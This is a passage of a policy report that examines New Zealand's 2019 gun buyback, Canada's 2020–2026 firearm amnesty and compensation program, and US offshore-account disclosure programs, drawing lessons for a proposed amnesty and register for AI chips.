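On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. Six days later the government reclassified many semi-automatic guns by executive order, and on 11 April Parliament passed a law, almost unanimously, that banned them along with large magazines and certain parts. The buyback opened on 20 June and closed on 20 December, according to the Office of the Auditor-General's *Implementing the firearms buy-back and amnesty scheme* (2020). Australia's buyback had lasted twice as long in most states. An owner who kept a banned gun after the deadline risked up to five years in prison, according to NPR (2019).

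Until then, the government promised not to prosecute people for possessing the newly banned items. This promise was closer to transactional immunity than to use immunity, because it covered the possession itself. People without a gun license, and people whose guns had been illegal before the ban, could also surrender their guns without prosecution, but they received no money for them. New Zealand based this rule on Australia's experience, and two Australians helped design the scheme.

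Unlike Australia, New Zealand recorded how many guns were handed in on these terms. These guns made up 8.7 percent of those collected by the deadline, or roughly 4,900. Some people therefore handed in guns for immunity alone, though the audit doesn't estimate how many could have done so.

### Paying for condition

The consultancy KPMG drew up the price list after talking to importers, dealers, collectors and auctioneers. Each model's base price was its market value just before March 2019. RNZ's *Banned weapons government details compensation* adds that the government subtracted the seller's profit margin. Owners received 95 percent of the base price for a new or near-new gun, 70 percent for a used one that still worked well, and 25 percent for a broken or unsafe one.

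The New Zealand Gazette's *Prohibited Firearms Buy-Back Price List* gives an AR-15 rifle made by Aero Precision a base price of $3,000, in New Zealand dollars. The owner got $2,850 if it was near-new, $2,100 if it was used and $750 if it was in poor condition. Assessors graded 58 percent of all surrendered guns as near-new and only 2 percent as poor, which leaves 40 percent as used. With that mix, the average payment was about 84 percent of the base price:

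$$0.58 \times 0.95 + 0.40 \times 0.70 + 0.02 \times 0.25 \approx 0.84$$

For the Aero Precision rifle, that comes to about $2,500.

Paying by grade means that an assessor's opinion can change the payment substantially. On this rifle, a grade of "used" instead of "near-new" lowered the payment by $750, and "poor" instead of "used" lowered it by another $1,350. Owners could ask for a review by a second assessor, then by police officers, and finally by a judge, and police raised 175 payments after reassessing guns. Chips should be easier to grade, because an assessor could run a standard test on each one and base the payment on its measured performance.

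Some dealers thought the scheme had the wrong prices. Greg Carvell, a gun shop owner who attended KPMG's workshop, told RNZ (2019) that nearly all the dealers there had called the three grades an oversimplification. He also said some of the values dealers supplied already allowed for wear, but the list seemed to use them as base prices. If so, the scheme deducted for the same wear twice for some owners. A used rifle worth $3,000 when new might have been listed at $2,100, and its owner would have received 70 percent of that, or $1,470.

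Most owners who took part seem to have been satisfied. A research company interviewed 438 people at 19 collection events in September 2019, and 78 percent thought their payment was fair. But the survey covered only people who attended, and owners who found the price insulting had little reason to attend. Ernst & Young, which audited the scheme while it was running, advised police to track the mood of gun owners generally as an early sign of whether the scheme would succeed. Apart from the survey, police had no formal way to track it. The share of owners who stayed away because of the price, or because they distrusted the police, is therefore unknown.

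On 2 December, less than three weeks before the deadline, a data breach gave owners a new reason to distrust the police. A contractor had changed the computer system without permission, which let a gun dealer open the records of 436 people, 34 of them in enough detail to show bank account and license numbers. Police shut off public access, so owners had to register by telephone or in person. A list of where guns are kept is useful to burglars, and so is a list of buildings that hold AI chips. In the earlier inequality, a leak raises *c*, the cost of declaring, even if the state keeps its promise not to prosecute.

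### When the guns came in

By 18 June, two days before the price list came out, owners had handed in 672 guns and declared another 4,815 online, which they kept at home until police could collect them. Some owners were evidently willing to declare before they knew what they would be paid. The total was close to 20,000 at the halfway point, according to Newstalk ZB's *Auditor-General to assess effectiveness of gun buyback scheme*. It reached 56,250 on the last day, so nearly two-thirds of the guns came in during the second half.

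The New Zealand Police's *Police praise firearms owners’ response to the buy-back* (2019) reports more than 4,154 hand-ins in the last week. If these are the same as the roughly 36,000 transactions the auditors counted, that is about three times the weekly average. The data breach clearly didn't stop people from coming, although even more might have come without it.

Procrastination can explain the rush at the end, but probably not all of the slow start. The first collection event wasn't held until 13 July. Gun shops began accepting guns in mid-September and eventually took in about 11 percent of the total. Around the same time, gunsmiths began modifying guns so that owners could lawfully keep them, with a subsidy of up to $300. The price list grew from 314 models in June to 454 in late October. Someone with an unlisted rifle had good reason to wait, and a three-month buyback would have closed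 before the list was finished. The length of an amnesty therefore matters less if the government has its prices and procedures ready on the first day.

### The count and the bill

By 13 February 2020 police had counted 61,332 surrendered or modified guns. They had also received 1,750 applications from people who wanted to keep banned guns for purposes such as pest control or collecting.

Payments to owners had reached $102 million when the scheme closed, and police expected them to total about $120 million. Running the scheme was expected to cost up to $35 million, nearly double the $18 million budgeted. That is 29 cents for every dollar paid to owners, compared with 19 cents in Australia, excluding advertising. Computing and consultants accounted for about two-thirds of the running costs by the end of 2019. Each of the 605 collection events typically needed at least 16 police staff and nine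 contractors. The true cost was higher because police didn't record the hours of ordinary officers who helped part-time.

Parliament had set aside $150 million for the payments. The average cost was about $1,960 a gun, including what owners received for magazines and parts. If owners had handed in 240,000 banned guns, the total at that rate would have been about $470 million. A chip buyback with an equally poor estimate of how many chips are privately held might run out of money if most owners complied.

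### Anywhere from a quarter to all of them

New Zealand once registered ordinary guns. In the 1970s officials found that 66 percent of the entries contained errors, and the government later decided that a paper register cost more than it was worth. From 1983 it licensed owners but kept no record of most of their guns.

In 2019 police started from a rough total of all guns in the country and guessed what share the ban covered. For their first estimate, they assumed that there were 759,000 rifles and 379,000 shotguns, and that the ban covered 5 to 20 percent of the rifles and 1 to 2 percent of the shotguns. They then added the 13,175 military-style guns on their records. For a second estimate two weeks later, they took 5 to 20 percent of 1.2 million guns. KPMG repeated the first method with a slightly higher number of military-style guns.

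| Estimate | Low | High | Completeness at 61,332 guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police, 20 March 2019 | 54,910 | 172,525 | 112% to 36% |
| Police, 2 April 2019 | 60,000 | 240,000 | 102% to 26% |
| KPMG, 7 June 2019 | 56,021 | 173,636 | 109% to 35% |

Across the whole range, completeness is

$$\frac{61{,}332}{54{,}910} \approx 1.12 \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{61{,}332}{240{,}000} \approx 0.26$$

A collection rate of 112 percent is impossible, so all three low estimates must have been too low. The number of guns still missing could have been anywhere from almost none to about 179,000.

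Politicians favoured whichever end of the range of police estimates suited them. The police minister, Stuart Nash, told a broadcaster he thought the government had most of the banned guns and didn't believe 170,000 remained. Mark Mitchell of the opposition National Party put the original stock at 170,000 to 240,000, according to The Canberra Times' *NZ's gun buyback ends*. David Seymour, who led the smaller ACT party, also used 240,000 when he called the scheme misguided in Scoop's *$139m gun buyback a disaster from start to finish*.

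Nearly all of this disagreement comes from one guess, the share of rifles that the ban covered. With the rest of the first low estimate unchanged, police collected every banned gun if the ban covered just under 6 percent of rifles, and 57 percent of banned guns if it covered 12 percent.

Police asked the New Zealand Institute of Economic Research, a consultancy, whether better data could show how many guns were banned. The institute had moderate confidence in estimates of the total number of guns but little in those of the banned share, and thought this would remain true even after a large investment in data. Import records use categories that don't match the ban. Owners could also turn a lawful semi-automatic into a military-style one by fitting a large magazine.

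The draft chip treaty has a similar weakness, because an owner can move 12 H100s into or out of a covered cluster by connecting or disconnecting a cable. The number of small covered clusters would therefore be very hard to estimate, even with perfect sales records.

### The guns that police had on record

Police did have records of the military-style guns, because owners had needed a special endorsement on their licenses. The latest count was 15,037, and police telephoned the owners directly. By 20 February 2020 owners had handed in 10,009 of these guns, and another 4,211 were going through an official process, such as an application to keep them. Police had accounted for 95 percent, close to the 96 percent of registered guns that the Australian Capital Territory collected.

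The other 817 were not necessarily hidden. Some owners had already made their guns lawful, and some records were wrong. Police explain in the Office of the Auditor-General's *Progress in addressing audit findings from the 2020 firearms buy-back and amnesty* that when one owner sold such a gun to another, they sometimes added it to the buyer's license without removing it from the seller's. The seller then appeared to be missing a gun that someone else had surrendered. A chip register could likewise list chips under owners who have already sold them, unless each sale updates both parties' entries at once.

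These records say little about the rest of the stock. Only about one in six of the 61,332 guns had been on them.

The Auditor-General recommended in 2020 that police find out how fully owners had complied. Two years later, police replied that they had done no further work on the original number, given the institute's advice. They had run a second buyback from February to May 2021, after Parliament passed a wider gun law.

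### What the registry can and cannot find

New Zealand opened a new national gun registry on 24 June 2023. License holders have five years to register all their guns, but many must do so earlier, for instance when they renew a license. After three years, 63 percent of license holders had registered 683,435 guns, and police expected the total to reach about 1.1 million by mid-2028, according to the New Zealand Police's *NZ gaining a complete picture of all lawfully-held firearms* (2026). The total had risen to 703,894 by the end of July 2026, according to the Firearms Safety Authority's *Licensing and Registry Snapshot* (2026).

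This gives a partial check on the old estimates. Police had put the total at 1.15 million guns in March 2019, and subtracting the 61,000 leaves 1.09 million, almost exactly the total the registry is on track to reach. The close match may be a coincidence, since people have imported guns since then and the registry leaves out illegal owners. But the estimated total seems to have been roughly right, and the institute already had some confidence in that part of the estimate.

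The registry can't show whether the guess about banned rifles is right. People without a license can't register a gun, and a licensed owner who secretly kept an AR-15 would be confessing to a crime by entering it. In a 2020 statement published by Scoop, Brett Hudson, the National Party's police spokesman, predicted that the exact number would stay unknown even with a register.

Some of the guns that the buyback missed and that do turn up are lever-action, bolt-action and pump-action .22 rifles, which are illegal if they have a fixed magazine that holds more than ten rounds. Since June 2025, owners who register such a rifle may get permission to modify the magazine and keep the gun, and the Firearms Safety Authority's *What items must be registered* calls registration the only way to fix the problem. This is a small safe harbor for people who presumably never realized that the ban covered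 their rifle. But the owner has to declare the gun before learning what officials will allow, as with the American machine-gun forms before 1968.

New Zealand's gun regulator has no ready count of how often owners registered because they were converting a banned gun into a lawful one. It refused a request for the figure because staff would have had to read 4,750 records by hand (Firearms Safety Authority, 2026).

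Lawful guns are missing from the registry too. Police found 12 guns at the home of one man who had registered only five of them, in November 2023. He first said he had assumed the law would change, and later that he had forgotten (Inside Government, 2026). The Arms Act 2026, which took effect in September, kept the registry but moved gun regulation from the police to an independent body. The minister responsible, Nicole McKee, argued that people are more likely to comply and report problems when they trust the regulator, according to the New Zealand Government's *New firearms system takes effect* (2026). It is too soon to tell whether registrations will rise as a result.

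Police seizures are weak evidence against the highest estimates of how many banned guns the buyback missed. If 179,000 banned guns were still in circulation, they would make up about 14 percent of the country's guns. But the NZ Herald's *Firearms seizures in 2025* (2026) reports that only 120 of the 6,760 guns police seized in 2025, or 1.8 percent, were prohibited types. The evidence is weak because police mostly seize guns from people they already suspect of something, and a hobbyist who kept one banned rifle may never give them a reason to search.

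## Canada's firearms amnesty and compensation program, 2020 to 2026

Canada banned about 1,500 models of firearm in May 2020 and promised to compensate their owners, but individuals couldn't claim money until January 2026, and then had just over ten weeks to do so. The amnesty from prosecution began on the day of the ban and is still running, more than six and a half years later. In Australia and New Zealand, protection and payment mostly started and ended together, so Canada is a rare case where they can be studied separately. Individual owners declared about half as many guns as the government had budgeted for.

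### More than six years of amnesty

The ban followed a shooting in Nova Scotia in April 2020, in which a gunman killed 22 people. Cabinet imposed it by regulation, without a vote in Parliament, which later became the main issue in court. The government added 324 models in December 2024 and 179 more in March 2025. The three bans now cover about 2,500 models, including the AR-15 and variants that officials have identified since.

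Canada Gazette's *Order Declaring an Amnesty Period (2020)* (2020) protected people who held a gun license on the day of the ban and already had one of the newly banned guns. Owners of "restricted" guns, which had to be registered in Canada, also needed a registration certificate. Owners could have their guns permanently disabled, hand them to the police or export them, and could keep them in storage until then. Only people who hunted for food or under Indigenous rights could continue shooting them.

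This protection covered businesses as well as individuals, unlike the American promise of 1968, but it excluded anyone who had no license or had never registered a restricted gun. An AI chip amnesty on the same terms would protect a physics department surprised by a new rule, but not a company with smuggled H100s.

The amnesty was originally due to end on 30 April 2022. The government has since extended it four times.

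| Date of extension | New end date | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | 30 October 2023 | The compensation program wasn't ready |
| October 2023 | 30 October 2025 | Owners had disposed of very few guns and needed more time |
| October 2025 | 30 October 2026 | Owners needed time to use the compensation program and some new ways of handing guns in |
| June 2026 | 90 days after the Supreme Court rules | The court should decide the case first |

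The government itself gave the last three reasons. Taylor (2026) gives the first, in *Carney government extends amnesty covering banned firearms until after Supreme Court ruling*, to explain the repeated extensions in general.

By October 2023, after almost three and a half years, owners had turned in about 1,200 of the guns that had been on the register, according to Canada Gazette's *Order Amending the Order Declaring an Amnesty Period (2020)* (2023). That was about 1 percent of the 110,292 registered guns that the ban covered. The government concluded that owners needed more time and extended the amnesty for a second time. But owners had already had plenty of time, and they still had no way to get paid. A Global News report, *Liberals quietly extend ‘assault-style’ firearms amnesty to Oct. 2025* (2023), described the buyback as "yet-to-be-developed". Owners could expect compensation if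 they waited, whereas handing in a rifle in 2021 got them nothing.

### Ten weeks to claim payment

The government first tested the program in the fall of 2025, in a six-week pilot that collected 25 guns in one area with few gun owners. In *Assault-Style Firearms Compensation Program Pilot*, the government acknowledges that participants had little time between the announcement and the deadline, and promises a much longer declaration period for the whole country.

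The declaration period ran for 72 days, from 19 January to 31 March 2026. When it closed, 37,869 people had declared more than 67,000 guns, an average of about 1.8 each, according to the Government of Canada's *Declaration period for the Assault-Style Firearms Compensation Program closing* (2026). The number of guns later rose to more than 68,000 because officials finished processing cases that owners had opened before the deadline and made exceptions for soldiers and police officers serving abroad.

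Many owners left it late. On 23 March the public safety minister, Gary Anandasangaree, announced a total of more than 51,000, as reported in paNOW's *Feds say more than 51,000 firearms reported as compensation program nears close* (2026). Owners had therefore declared about 800 guns a day over the first 64 days. They declared the other 16,000 in the last eight days, at about 2,000 a day:

$$\frac{67{,}000 - 51{,}000}{8} = 2{,}000$$

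Almost a quarter of the guns came in during the last ninth of the period, at two and a half times the earlier rate. New Zealand's six-month buyback had a similar-sized rush in its last week, so a closing date seems to produce a rush whether owners have ten weeks or twenty-six. Ten weeks may still have been too short, since some people who missed the deadline might have used an extra month.

The long amnesty without payment had achieved almost nothing. Owners declared more guns on an average day in early 2026 than they had turned in during an average year of that amnesty. Part of the difference is that filling in an online form is easier than taking a gun to a police station. The promise of payment also gave owners a reason to keep their guns until they could be paid for them.

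### Half of what?

The government had set aside money for 136,000 guns belonging to individuals. Rebel News' *Public Safety Canada lists $58.4 million in buyback payouts to gun owners*, an article from a right-wing outlet, cites a later official count of 68,717. On those figures, completeness was 51 percent:

$$\frac{68{,}717}{136{,}000} \approx 0.51$$

The Canadian Coalition for Firearm Rights, the country's largest gun lobby, says far more guns were eligible. If there were twice as many as the official figure, owners declared only 25 percent of them. Anandasangaree has stood by the official figure.

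An earlier official estimate, from 2023, put the stock at 150,000, made up of 110,292 registered guns and 39,708 that owners had never had to register. The second number is the round total minus the registered guns, not a separate count. The estimate also covered only the 2020 ban and didn't separate dealers' guns from those of individuals, so it isn't directly comparable with the 136,000.

Officials have no good way to improve on these figures. According to the Canada Gazette's *Order Amending Certain Orders Made Under the Criminal Code* (2025), the government planned to calculate compliance for the unregistered guns from the number of people who declared them. This is circular, because the calculation leaves out owners who declare nothing. A chip authority that estimated the stock from its own declaration forms would likewise find high compliance even if many chips went undeclared.

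In the Australian Capital Territory and New Zealand, police accounted for about 95 percent of the guns on their records. The guns that Canadian individuals declared would amount to only 62 percent of the 110,292 registered guns, even if all of them had been on the register. Unless dealers held a large share of the registered guns, many owners ignored the offer although the government knew their names and addresses.

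Near-certain detection puts little pressure on gun owners while the penalty is suspended. In Canada, nobody on the register risked prosecution on 1 April 2026, because the amnesty was still in force. Under Canada Gazette's *Order Amending Certain Orders Declaring an Amnesty Period* (2026), the registrar will write to people who still have a registered gun when the amnesty ends, and will give their details to local police if they do nothing. In Canberra, the payments and the protection ended on the same day in 1997, so an owner on the register who refused the money soon risked prosecution.

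### How many guns has the state collected?

A declaration in this program was only a claim for payment, and the owner kept the gun until officials arranged to take or disable it. Officials began assessing claims in April and planned to finish collecting in the fall. The government has not published a count of the guns it collected from individuals. It promised a report only after operations end and gave no date, in an answer to Parliament on 4 December, according to Rebel News' *No appeal if Ottawa cuts your gun buyback payment, Public Safety admits*.

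Federal spending gives a rough idea of how many guns the government had paid for. The first Rebel News article reported an entry of $58.4 million (in Canadian dollars) for individuals in federal spending records, dated the end of September. That would cover about 58,000 guns at an average of $1,000 each, or 29,000 at $2,000. Spread over all 68,717 declared guns, it comes to only $850 each, so the government probably still had many left to pay for.

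In early October, Blacklock's Reporter's *Find 41% Of Banned Firearms* (2026) summarized records as showing that owners had surrendered fewer than half of the banned guns to police. The headline gives no estimate of the stock. If the stock is the official 136,000, 41 percent is about 55,800 guns. If the 41 percent is instead the 68,717 guns that individuals declared, the stock would be about 168,000, which matches neither official estimate.

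The first reading seems more likely. It fits the word "surrendered", and 55,800 is a little below the number of declared guns that officials could collect. Owners had declared 8,589 guns in Alberta and Saskatchewan, where nobody was collecting them, which leaves about 60,000 in the rest of the country. But this is a reconstruction, and the government hasn't confirmed the number.

### Why dealers came forward

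Gun dealers and other businesses had two chances to claim compensation. The first ran from November 2024 to April 2025, covered only the guns banned in 2020, and collected just over 12,000. The second opened in April 2026 and also covered the two later bans. By the time it closed on 4 June, businesses had claimed more than 61,900 guns (Government of Canada, *Firearms compensation program for businesses closes*, 2026), nearly as many as individual owners declared.

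The jump between the two phases probably reflects how many banned guns dealers still had in stock more than how willing they were to take part. By late 2024, dealers had had four and a half years to export the guns banned in 2020 or return them to manufacturers. The later bans covered models that dealers had been selling until the day before.

Dealers also had better reasons than individuals to accept compensation. A hobbyist may be fond of a rifle and can keep it in a safe at little cost, but a rifle that a shop can't sell ties up money and storage space. Dealers need their licenses to stay in business, and one claim can cover hundreds of guns. They could send guns away by carrier, and Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending the Shipment by Post of Certain Prohibited Firearms* (2025) extended a postal option to the newer models. Most individuals had to make an appointment and bring the gun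 in.

Dealers claimed compensation in the second phase even though the Supreme Court had agreed to hear the challenge before it opened. This may be partly because the appeal concerns only the 2020 ban, so a victory wouldn't automatically lift the later bans on other guns in their stock. The dealers' response was large, but nobody has published an estimate of how many banned guns they held, so it is unclear whether they turned in a larger share than individuals did.

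The ban had already made the dealers' guns worthless to them as merchandise, which gave them a reason to claim compensation. A company with hidden AI chips is under no similar pressure, because it can keep earning money from an undeclared chip for as long as it can run it unnoticed. Although companies own most AI chips, the dealers' response is therefore less encouraging for a chip amnesty than it looks.

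### What might have put owners off

Owners had to declare their guns before they knew whether they would be paid. Officials started checking claims only after the declaration period had closed, and they could adjust the price if a gun didn't match its description. The government told Parliament in December that owners can't ask for a review of the payment, whereas New Zealand's owners could. The government already knew about registered guns, but owners of unregistered ones had to reveal them before learning the terms.

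Some owners may also have worried about the budget, which covered 136,000 guns. Anyone who believed the Coalition's higher count of eligible guns could reasonably doubt that there was enough money to pay everyone. Owners claimed for only half the expected number, so the money didn't run out, and in June the government said it would pay all declared owners whose guns passed validation. By then declarations had been closed for more than two months, too late to reassure owners who had stayed away.

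Laws in Alberta and Saskatchewan kept the program from operating there, according to a bulletin by the gun-control group PolySeSouvient (2026), so nobody would collect the guns of owners who had declared on time. Provincial opposition may also have discouraged people from declaring. Albertans declared 7,334 guns, while British Columbia, with only a slightly larger population, declared 15,600 (Government of Canada, *Number of assault-style firearms declared by province and territory*, 2026).

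Ontario's government also rejected the policy, but its residents declared 27,487 guns, roughly in line with the province's share of the population. So a premier's disapproval may matter less than a law that stops the police from helping. But Alberta and British Columbia differ in other ways, and nobody knows how many banned guns each had.

Chip owners could face the same problem wherever regional governments control the police or the power supply. A national government that offers payment or immunity needs to be able to deliver it everywhere before asking owners to identify themselves.

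### Two accounts of the shortfall

In February 2026 Anandasangaree partly blamed the government for dwindling support among premiers and city police forces, saying the program took too long to launch. He also blamed misinformation from the gun lobby. At the announcement in March, a fellow minister, Nathalie Provost, who survived a shooting, tried to dispel the idea that Ottawa was banning rifles commonly used to shoot ducks and gophers. PolySeSouvient largely agrees with the government's explanation, but faults it for failing to counter the misinformation and points to obstruction by the two western provinces.

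Official announcements since then have made the result look better. In June the government reported that over 142,000 guns had been declared, collected or destroyed under the program. That figure includes dealers' guns, but the 136,000 the government had budgeted for does not, so the two can't be compared directly.

Gun owners' groups say the policy was wrong from the start, and both they and the opposition Conservatives argue that it wastes money and punishes people who obeyed the law. Records cited by Blacklock's Reporter also suggest that owners disagreed with the policy, since most did not regard themselves or their peers as an important cause of gun crime. If disagreement kept owners from taking part, better publicity would have achieved little. American owners of braced pistols likewise knew about their registration rule in 2023 and mostly ignored it.

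The Conservatives have promised to scrap the policy, so an owner could also hope for a change of government. No one knows how many owners stayed away because they were confused, objected on principle or chose to wait. The split matters because a clearer form would help the confused owners but not those who were waiting.

### When a court case makes waiting sensible

Opponents of the 2020 ban lost in the Federal Court in October 2023 and in the Federal Court of Appeal in April 2025. The Supreme Court agreed to hear their appeal on 19 March 2026, twelve days before the declaration period closed. Owners then had to choose between taking compensation now and waiting for a ruling that might let them keep their guns lawfully.

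Suppose the government offers $1,500 for a rifle that would be worth *V* = $2,000 to its owner if it became legal again. Let *x* be the chance that the court strikes down the ban, and *y* the chance that, if the ban survives, the government reopens the payments. If the amnesty lasts until after the judgment, the owner can wait without risking prosecution, and should do so if

$$xV + (1 - x)yP > P$$

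where *P* is the payment. After two defeats in the lower courts, an owner might put *x* at 30 percent. With no prospect of another payment, waiting is worth $600, so the owner should take the $1,500. With even odds of another payment, it is worth $1,125, which is still too little. If the owner is certain that the government will pay again, it is worth $1,650, and the owner waits.

The result therefore depends heavily on whether owners expect a second offer, as in the theory of anticipated amnesties, and it also depends on how much they value the gun. At *V* = $6,000, the owner waits even without expecting another payment, because 30 percent of $6,000 is $1,800. The people who wait because of a court case are mostly those strongly attached to what they own, who are also the least likely to sell at a market price.

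The news from the Supreme Court didn't visibly slow the declarations, which sped up in the last eight days. But the usual last-minute rush could have hidden a slowdown, and most of the committed opponents had probably made up their minds long before the news.

In March, waiting also carried a risk that the formula leaves out. The amnesty was still due to end on 30 October, probably before any judgment, and Anandasangaree had ruled out another extension. Owners who gave up the payment were therefore relying on the government to change its mind.

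The government extended the amnesty in June. Anandasangaree told Taylor that he stood by his earlier comments but hadn't anticipated the Supreme Court challenge, though an appeal should not have been very surprising after two rounds of litigation. The Coalition says it was ready to seek an injunction if the government hadn't acted. The extension also covers the guns banned in 2024 and 2025, even though the appeal is only about the 2020 ban.

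The government did not reopen the payments. Public Safety Canada's *Amnesty Orders Extensions* (2026) calls the existing program the only opportunity for compensation. Extending the amnesty but not the payments seems the right way to handle a pending case. Prosecuting people under a ban that the country's highest court might strike down would be harsh, but reopening the payments would have rewarded delay. However, the government had just broken its word about the amnesty deadline, so owners may not believe what it says about the payments either.

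On 30 October, the day the amnesty had been due to end, the Coalition told owners they could let the date "come and go without worry" (Wilson, 2026, *REMINDER*). Its president, Rod Giltaca, complained that the government would probably abandon its promise of compensation (Dhaliwal, 2026, *Will Ottawa force gun owners to surrender firearms without pay?*). Both statements are consistent with the terms, because owners who waited are safe for now but will have to give up their guns without compensation if the ban survives.

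Chip owners would have more reason to wait if the amnesty let them keep running their chips. The Canadian litigation began in 2020 and should end in 2027, which is longer than the roughly five years a chip lasts. An owner who could use the chips freely throughout such a case would have little reason to care who won. Canada's amnesty avoided most of this problem by requiring nearly all owners to keep their guns in storage. A chip amnesty could require undeclared chips to stay switched off, though inspectors would struggle to enforce this on clusters they hadn't found.

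A government could also promise to delete chip declarations and end the monitoring if a court struck down the law, so that owners who declared early would have much less to regret. An owner who complies early with a gun buyback may lose the rifle for good, because a destroyed rifle can't be returned if the ban is overturned.

The Supreme Court heard four appeals together on 9 and 10 November 2026. *Opponents of assault-style firearm ban reach ‘end of the line’* (Otis, 2026) calls the case the opponents' last legal chance to overturn the ban. The central question is whether cabinet could ban these guns without Parliament, according to *Firearm amnesty extended* (2026), by the hunting and fishing federation OFAH. The judges were still considering their decision on 27 November (Bulowski, 2026, *Supreme Court to have final say on federal firearms ban*). If they ruled on 1 June 2027, the amnesty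 would end on 30 August, seven years and four months after it began.

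## Voluntary disclosure of hidden foreign bank accounts in the United States

Americans who keep money in foreign banks must report the accounts to the government every year, and for decades many of them did not. From 2009 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) offered a series of deals that let them avoid prosecution if they reported the accounts and paid the tax and a penalty. As with a chip register, owners keep what they declare and the government records it. The evidence is also better than for guns, because researchers could match people's account reports to their tax returns. They found that tougher enforcement led about 50,000 people to come forward in 2009, most of them without using the IRS's deal.

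### A form for everyone with more than $10,000 abroad

US citizens, residents, companies and trusts must file a Report of Foreign Bank and Financial Accounts (FBAR) for any year in which their foreign accounts together held more than $10,000 at any time. They give each account's number and its highest value, and file the form separately from their tax return.

The $10,000 reporting threshold applies to the combined balance of all a person's accounts, including those held through a shell company, so nobody can avoid reporting $18,000 by splitting it between two banks. The draft chip treaty counts each cluster separately, so owners have an incentive to split them. Applying the threshold to each owner's total would remove that incentive, but it would also cover companies with a couple of chips in each of a dozen offices.

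When the programs began, the penalty for deliberately not filing a foreign account report was $100,000 or half the balance, whichever was greater, for each violation. An owner who hid $1 million for six years risked up to $3 million in penalties, as well as the unpaid tax and possibly prison. For an honest mistake, the maximum was $10,000 per violation, under a penalty introduced in 2004. The number of people filing jumped the next year, and *Taxing Hidden Wealth* (Johannesen, Langetieg and colleagues, 2019) gives the new penalty as a plausible explanation. If so, some people had been skipping the report because there was no penalty for forgetting it.

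### How the chance of detection rose

Even a $3 million penalty deterred few people while foreign banks kept their customers' names secret. That changed after Bradley Birkenfeld, a former UBS employee, revealed that the Swiss bank was helping Americans hide money behind anonymous companies. In July 2008 a federal judge let the IRS demand information about UBS's American customers without naming them. UBS paid $780 million to settle the criminal case in February 2009. The government also wanted the details of 52,000 customers, but UBS's executives would have faced criminal charges in Switzerland for handing them over. The two governments eventually agreed on 4,450 names.

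If officials had picked those names at random, each customer would have had an 8.6 percent chance of being on the list. But people widely believed that the list contained the richest and most flagrant evaders, so customers with large accounts had reason to expect a much higher chance, and those with small accounts a somewhat lower one.

The United States also signed agreements with six tax havens between 2008 and 2010, including Switzerland, Luxembourg and Panama. These let the IRS ask for a suspect's bank records, but only if it already had a name and some evidence, so it rarely used them. The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act, which became law in March 2010, pressed foreign banks to report every account held by an American taxpayer, without waiting for a request. The first reports weren't due until 2015, but Congress had been considering the bill since October 2009, so owners could expect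 the change well in advance.

Inspectors could ask chip sellers for records on named buyers, which would worry only the owners they already suspect, or for full customer lists, which would worry everyone who bought openly.

### Four programs, at rising prices

The first offshore program opened in March 2009. Participants filed six years of corrected tax returns and named their banks and anyone who had helped them. They paid the back tax with interest, a penalty of 20 percent of that tax, and an "offshore penalty" of 20 percent of the value of the hidden assets. If the ordinary penalties would have been lower, they paid those instead.

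| Program | Open | Offshore penalty | Participants and payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | March to October 2009 | 20% | About 15,000 people; $3.4 billion |
| 2011 | February to September 2011 | 25%; 12.5% for accounts up to $75,000; 5% for some people living abroad | About 15,000 people |
| 2012 | January 2012 to mid-2014 | 27.5% | 45,000 disclosures and $6.5 billion in all programs by 2014 |
| 2014 | Mid-2014 to September 2018 | 27.5%; 50% if the bank was publicly under investigation | 56,000 people and $11.1 billion in all programs by March 2018 |

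Apart from what participants had to pay, the terms stayed much the same. Participants escaped criminal prosecution, and people already under investigation for tax evasion could not join. An owner who feared being among the 4,450 UBS customers therefore had to come forward before the IRS received the list of their names.

The legal protection was weaker than the immunity Congress gave gun owners in 1968. According to the law firm Steptoe, the IRS's manual treats a voluntary disclosure as one factor among others in deciding whether to recommend prosecution. That wording doesn't stop prosecutors from using what a person discloses. But according to White & Case's *The IRS's "Stay Out of Jail" voluntary disclosure tax program is changing!*, the IRS has accepted voluntary disclosures since the 1950s, and that history probably reassured people more than the wording did. A new chip authority would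 have no such history, so it would need to make a stronger written promise.

Both early programs ran past their deadlines. The first was due to end on 23 September 2009, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *FBAR Penalties Reduced for Six Months* (2009), but stayed open until October. The second was due to end on 31 August 2011 and ended in September. The blog Federal Tax Crimes (2011) had warned that deciding at the last minute wouldn't work, because owners had to file all their corrected returns by the deadline and foreign banks take time to find old statements. Chip owners could have the same trouble getting invoices from a middleman who has gone out of business.

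Raising the penalty with each program was a sensible way to discourage waiting. On a $1 million account, the offshore penalty was $200,000 in 2009, $250,000 in 2011 and $275,000 in 2012. Someone who skipped the first program hoping for better terms faced a higher penalty later, unless they qualified for one of the new reduced rates. The IRS also applied reductions for small accounts and honest mistakes retroactively, so people in those groups didn't lose by coming forward early.

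The first two programs, each open for about seven months, took in roughly 2,100 people a month. Judging by the IRS's running totals, the 2012 program, which had no closing date, took in about 500 a month, and its successor took in little more than 200. In March 2018 the IRS announced that it would close the last program, citing falling demand as one reason. Only 600 people had used it in 2017. The lack of a deadline may have let people delay, but the penalties had also risen, and the most worried account holders had already come forward.

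### A cheaper route for honest mistakes

Some people had paid all their tax but had never heard of the FBAR. In 2009 the IRS told them to stay out of the program and just file the missing forms. The program suited people who feared prison, but it was a bad deal for people with no reason to fear it. Some who owed very little tax joined anyway and had to pay 20 percent of their savings, which Johannesen and colleagues identify as the main reason for the later changes to the penalties.

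According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2014), the 2011 program reduced the penalty rate to 5 percent for two groups living abroad: people who hadn't known they were American citizens, and people who had complied with the tax law of the country where they lived and had no more than $10,000 a year of income from the United States. A separate "streamlined" procedure later let some people living overseas who owed less than $1,500 in tax come forward at lower cost.

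In June 2014 the IRS greatly expanded the streamlined route. People living abroad who had mistakenly failed to report would pay no penalty, and those in the United States would pay 5 percent of the assets (Fortune, 2014). The IRS also raised penalties for deliberate evaders in the same announcement. In 2018 it said that about 65,000 people had used the streamlined route, more than had joined the four programs in nine years.

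After the programs closed, the IRS said that people who had committed no tax crime could still use the streamlined route, or could file a corrected or late return, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2019). The streamlined route gives no protection from prosecution, so an owner has to judge whether an investigator will see a past failure to report as a mistake.

For chips, this would mean a free route for the physics department and a more expensive one, with immunity from prosecution, for the buyer of smuggled hardware. Owners would choose between them according to what they feared. Because a guilty owner who took the free route could still be prosecuted, officials wouldn't have to establish everyone's motives before accepting a declaration.

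### What the tax records showed

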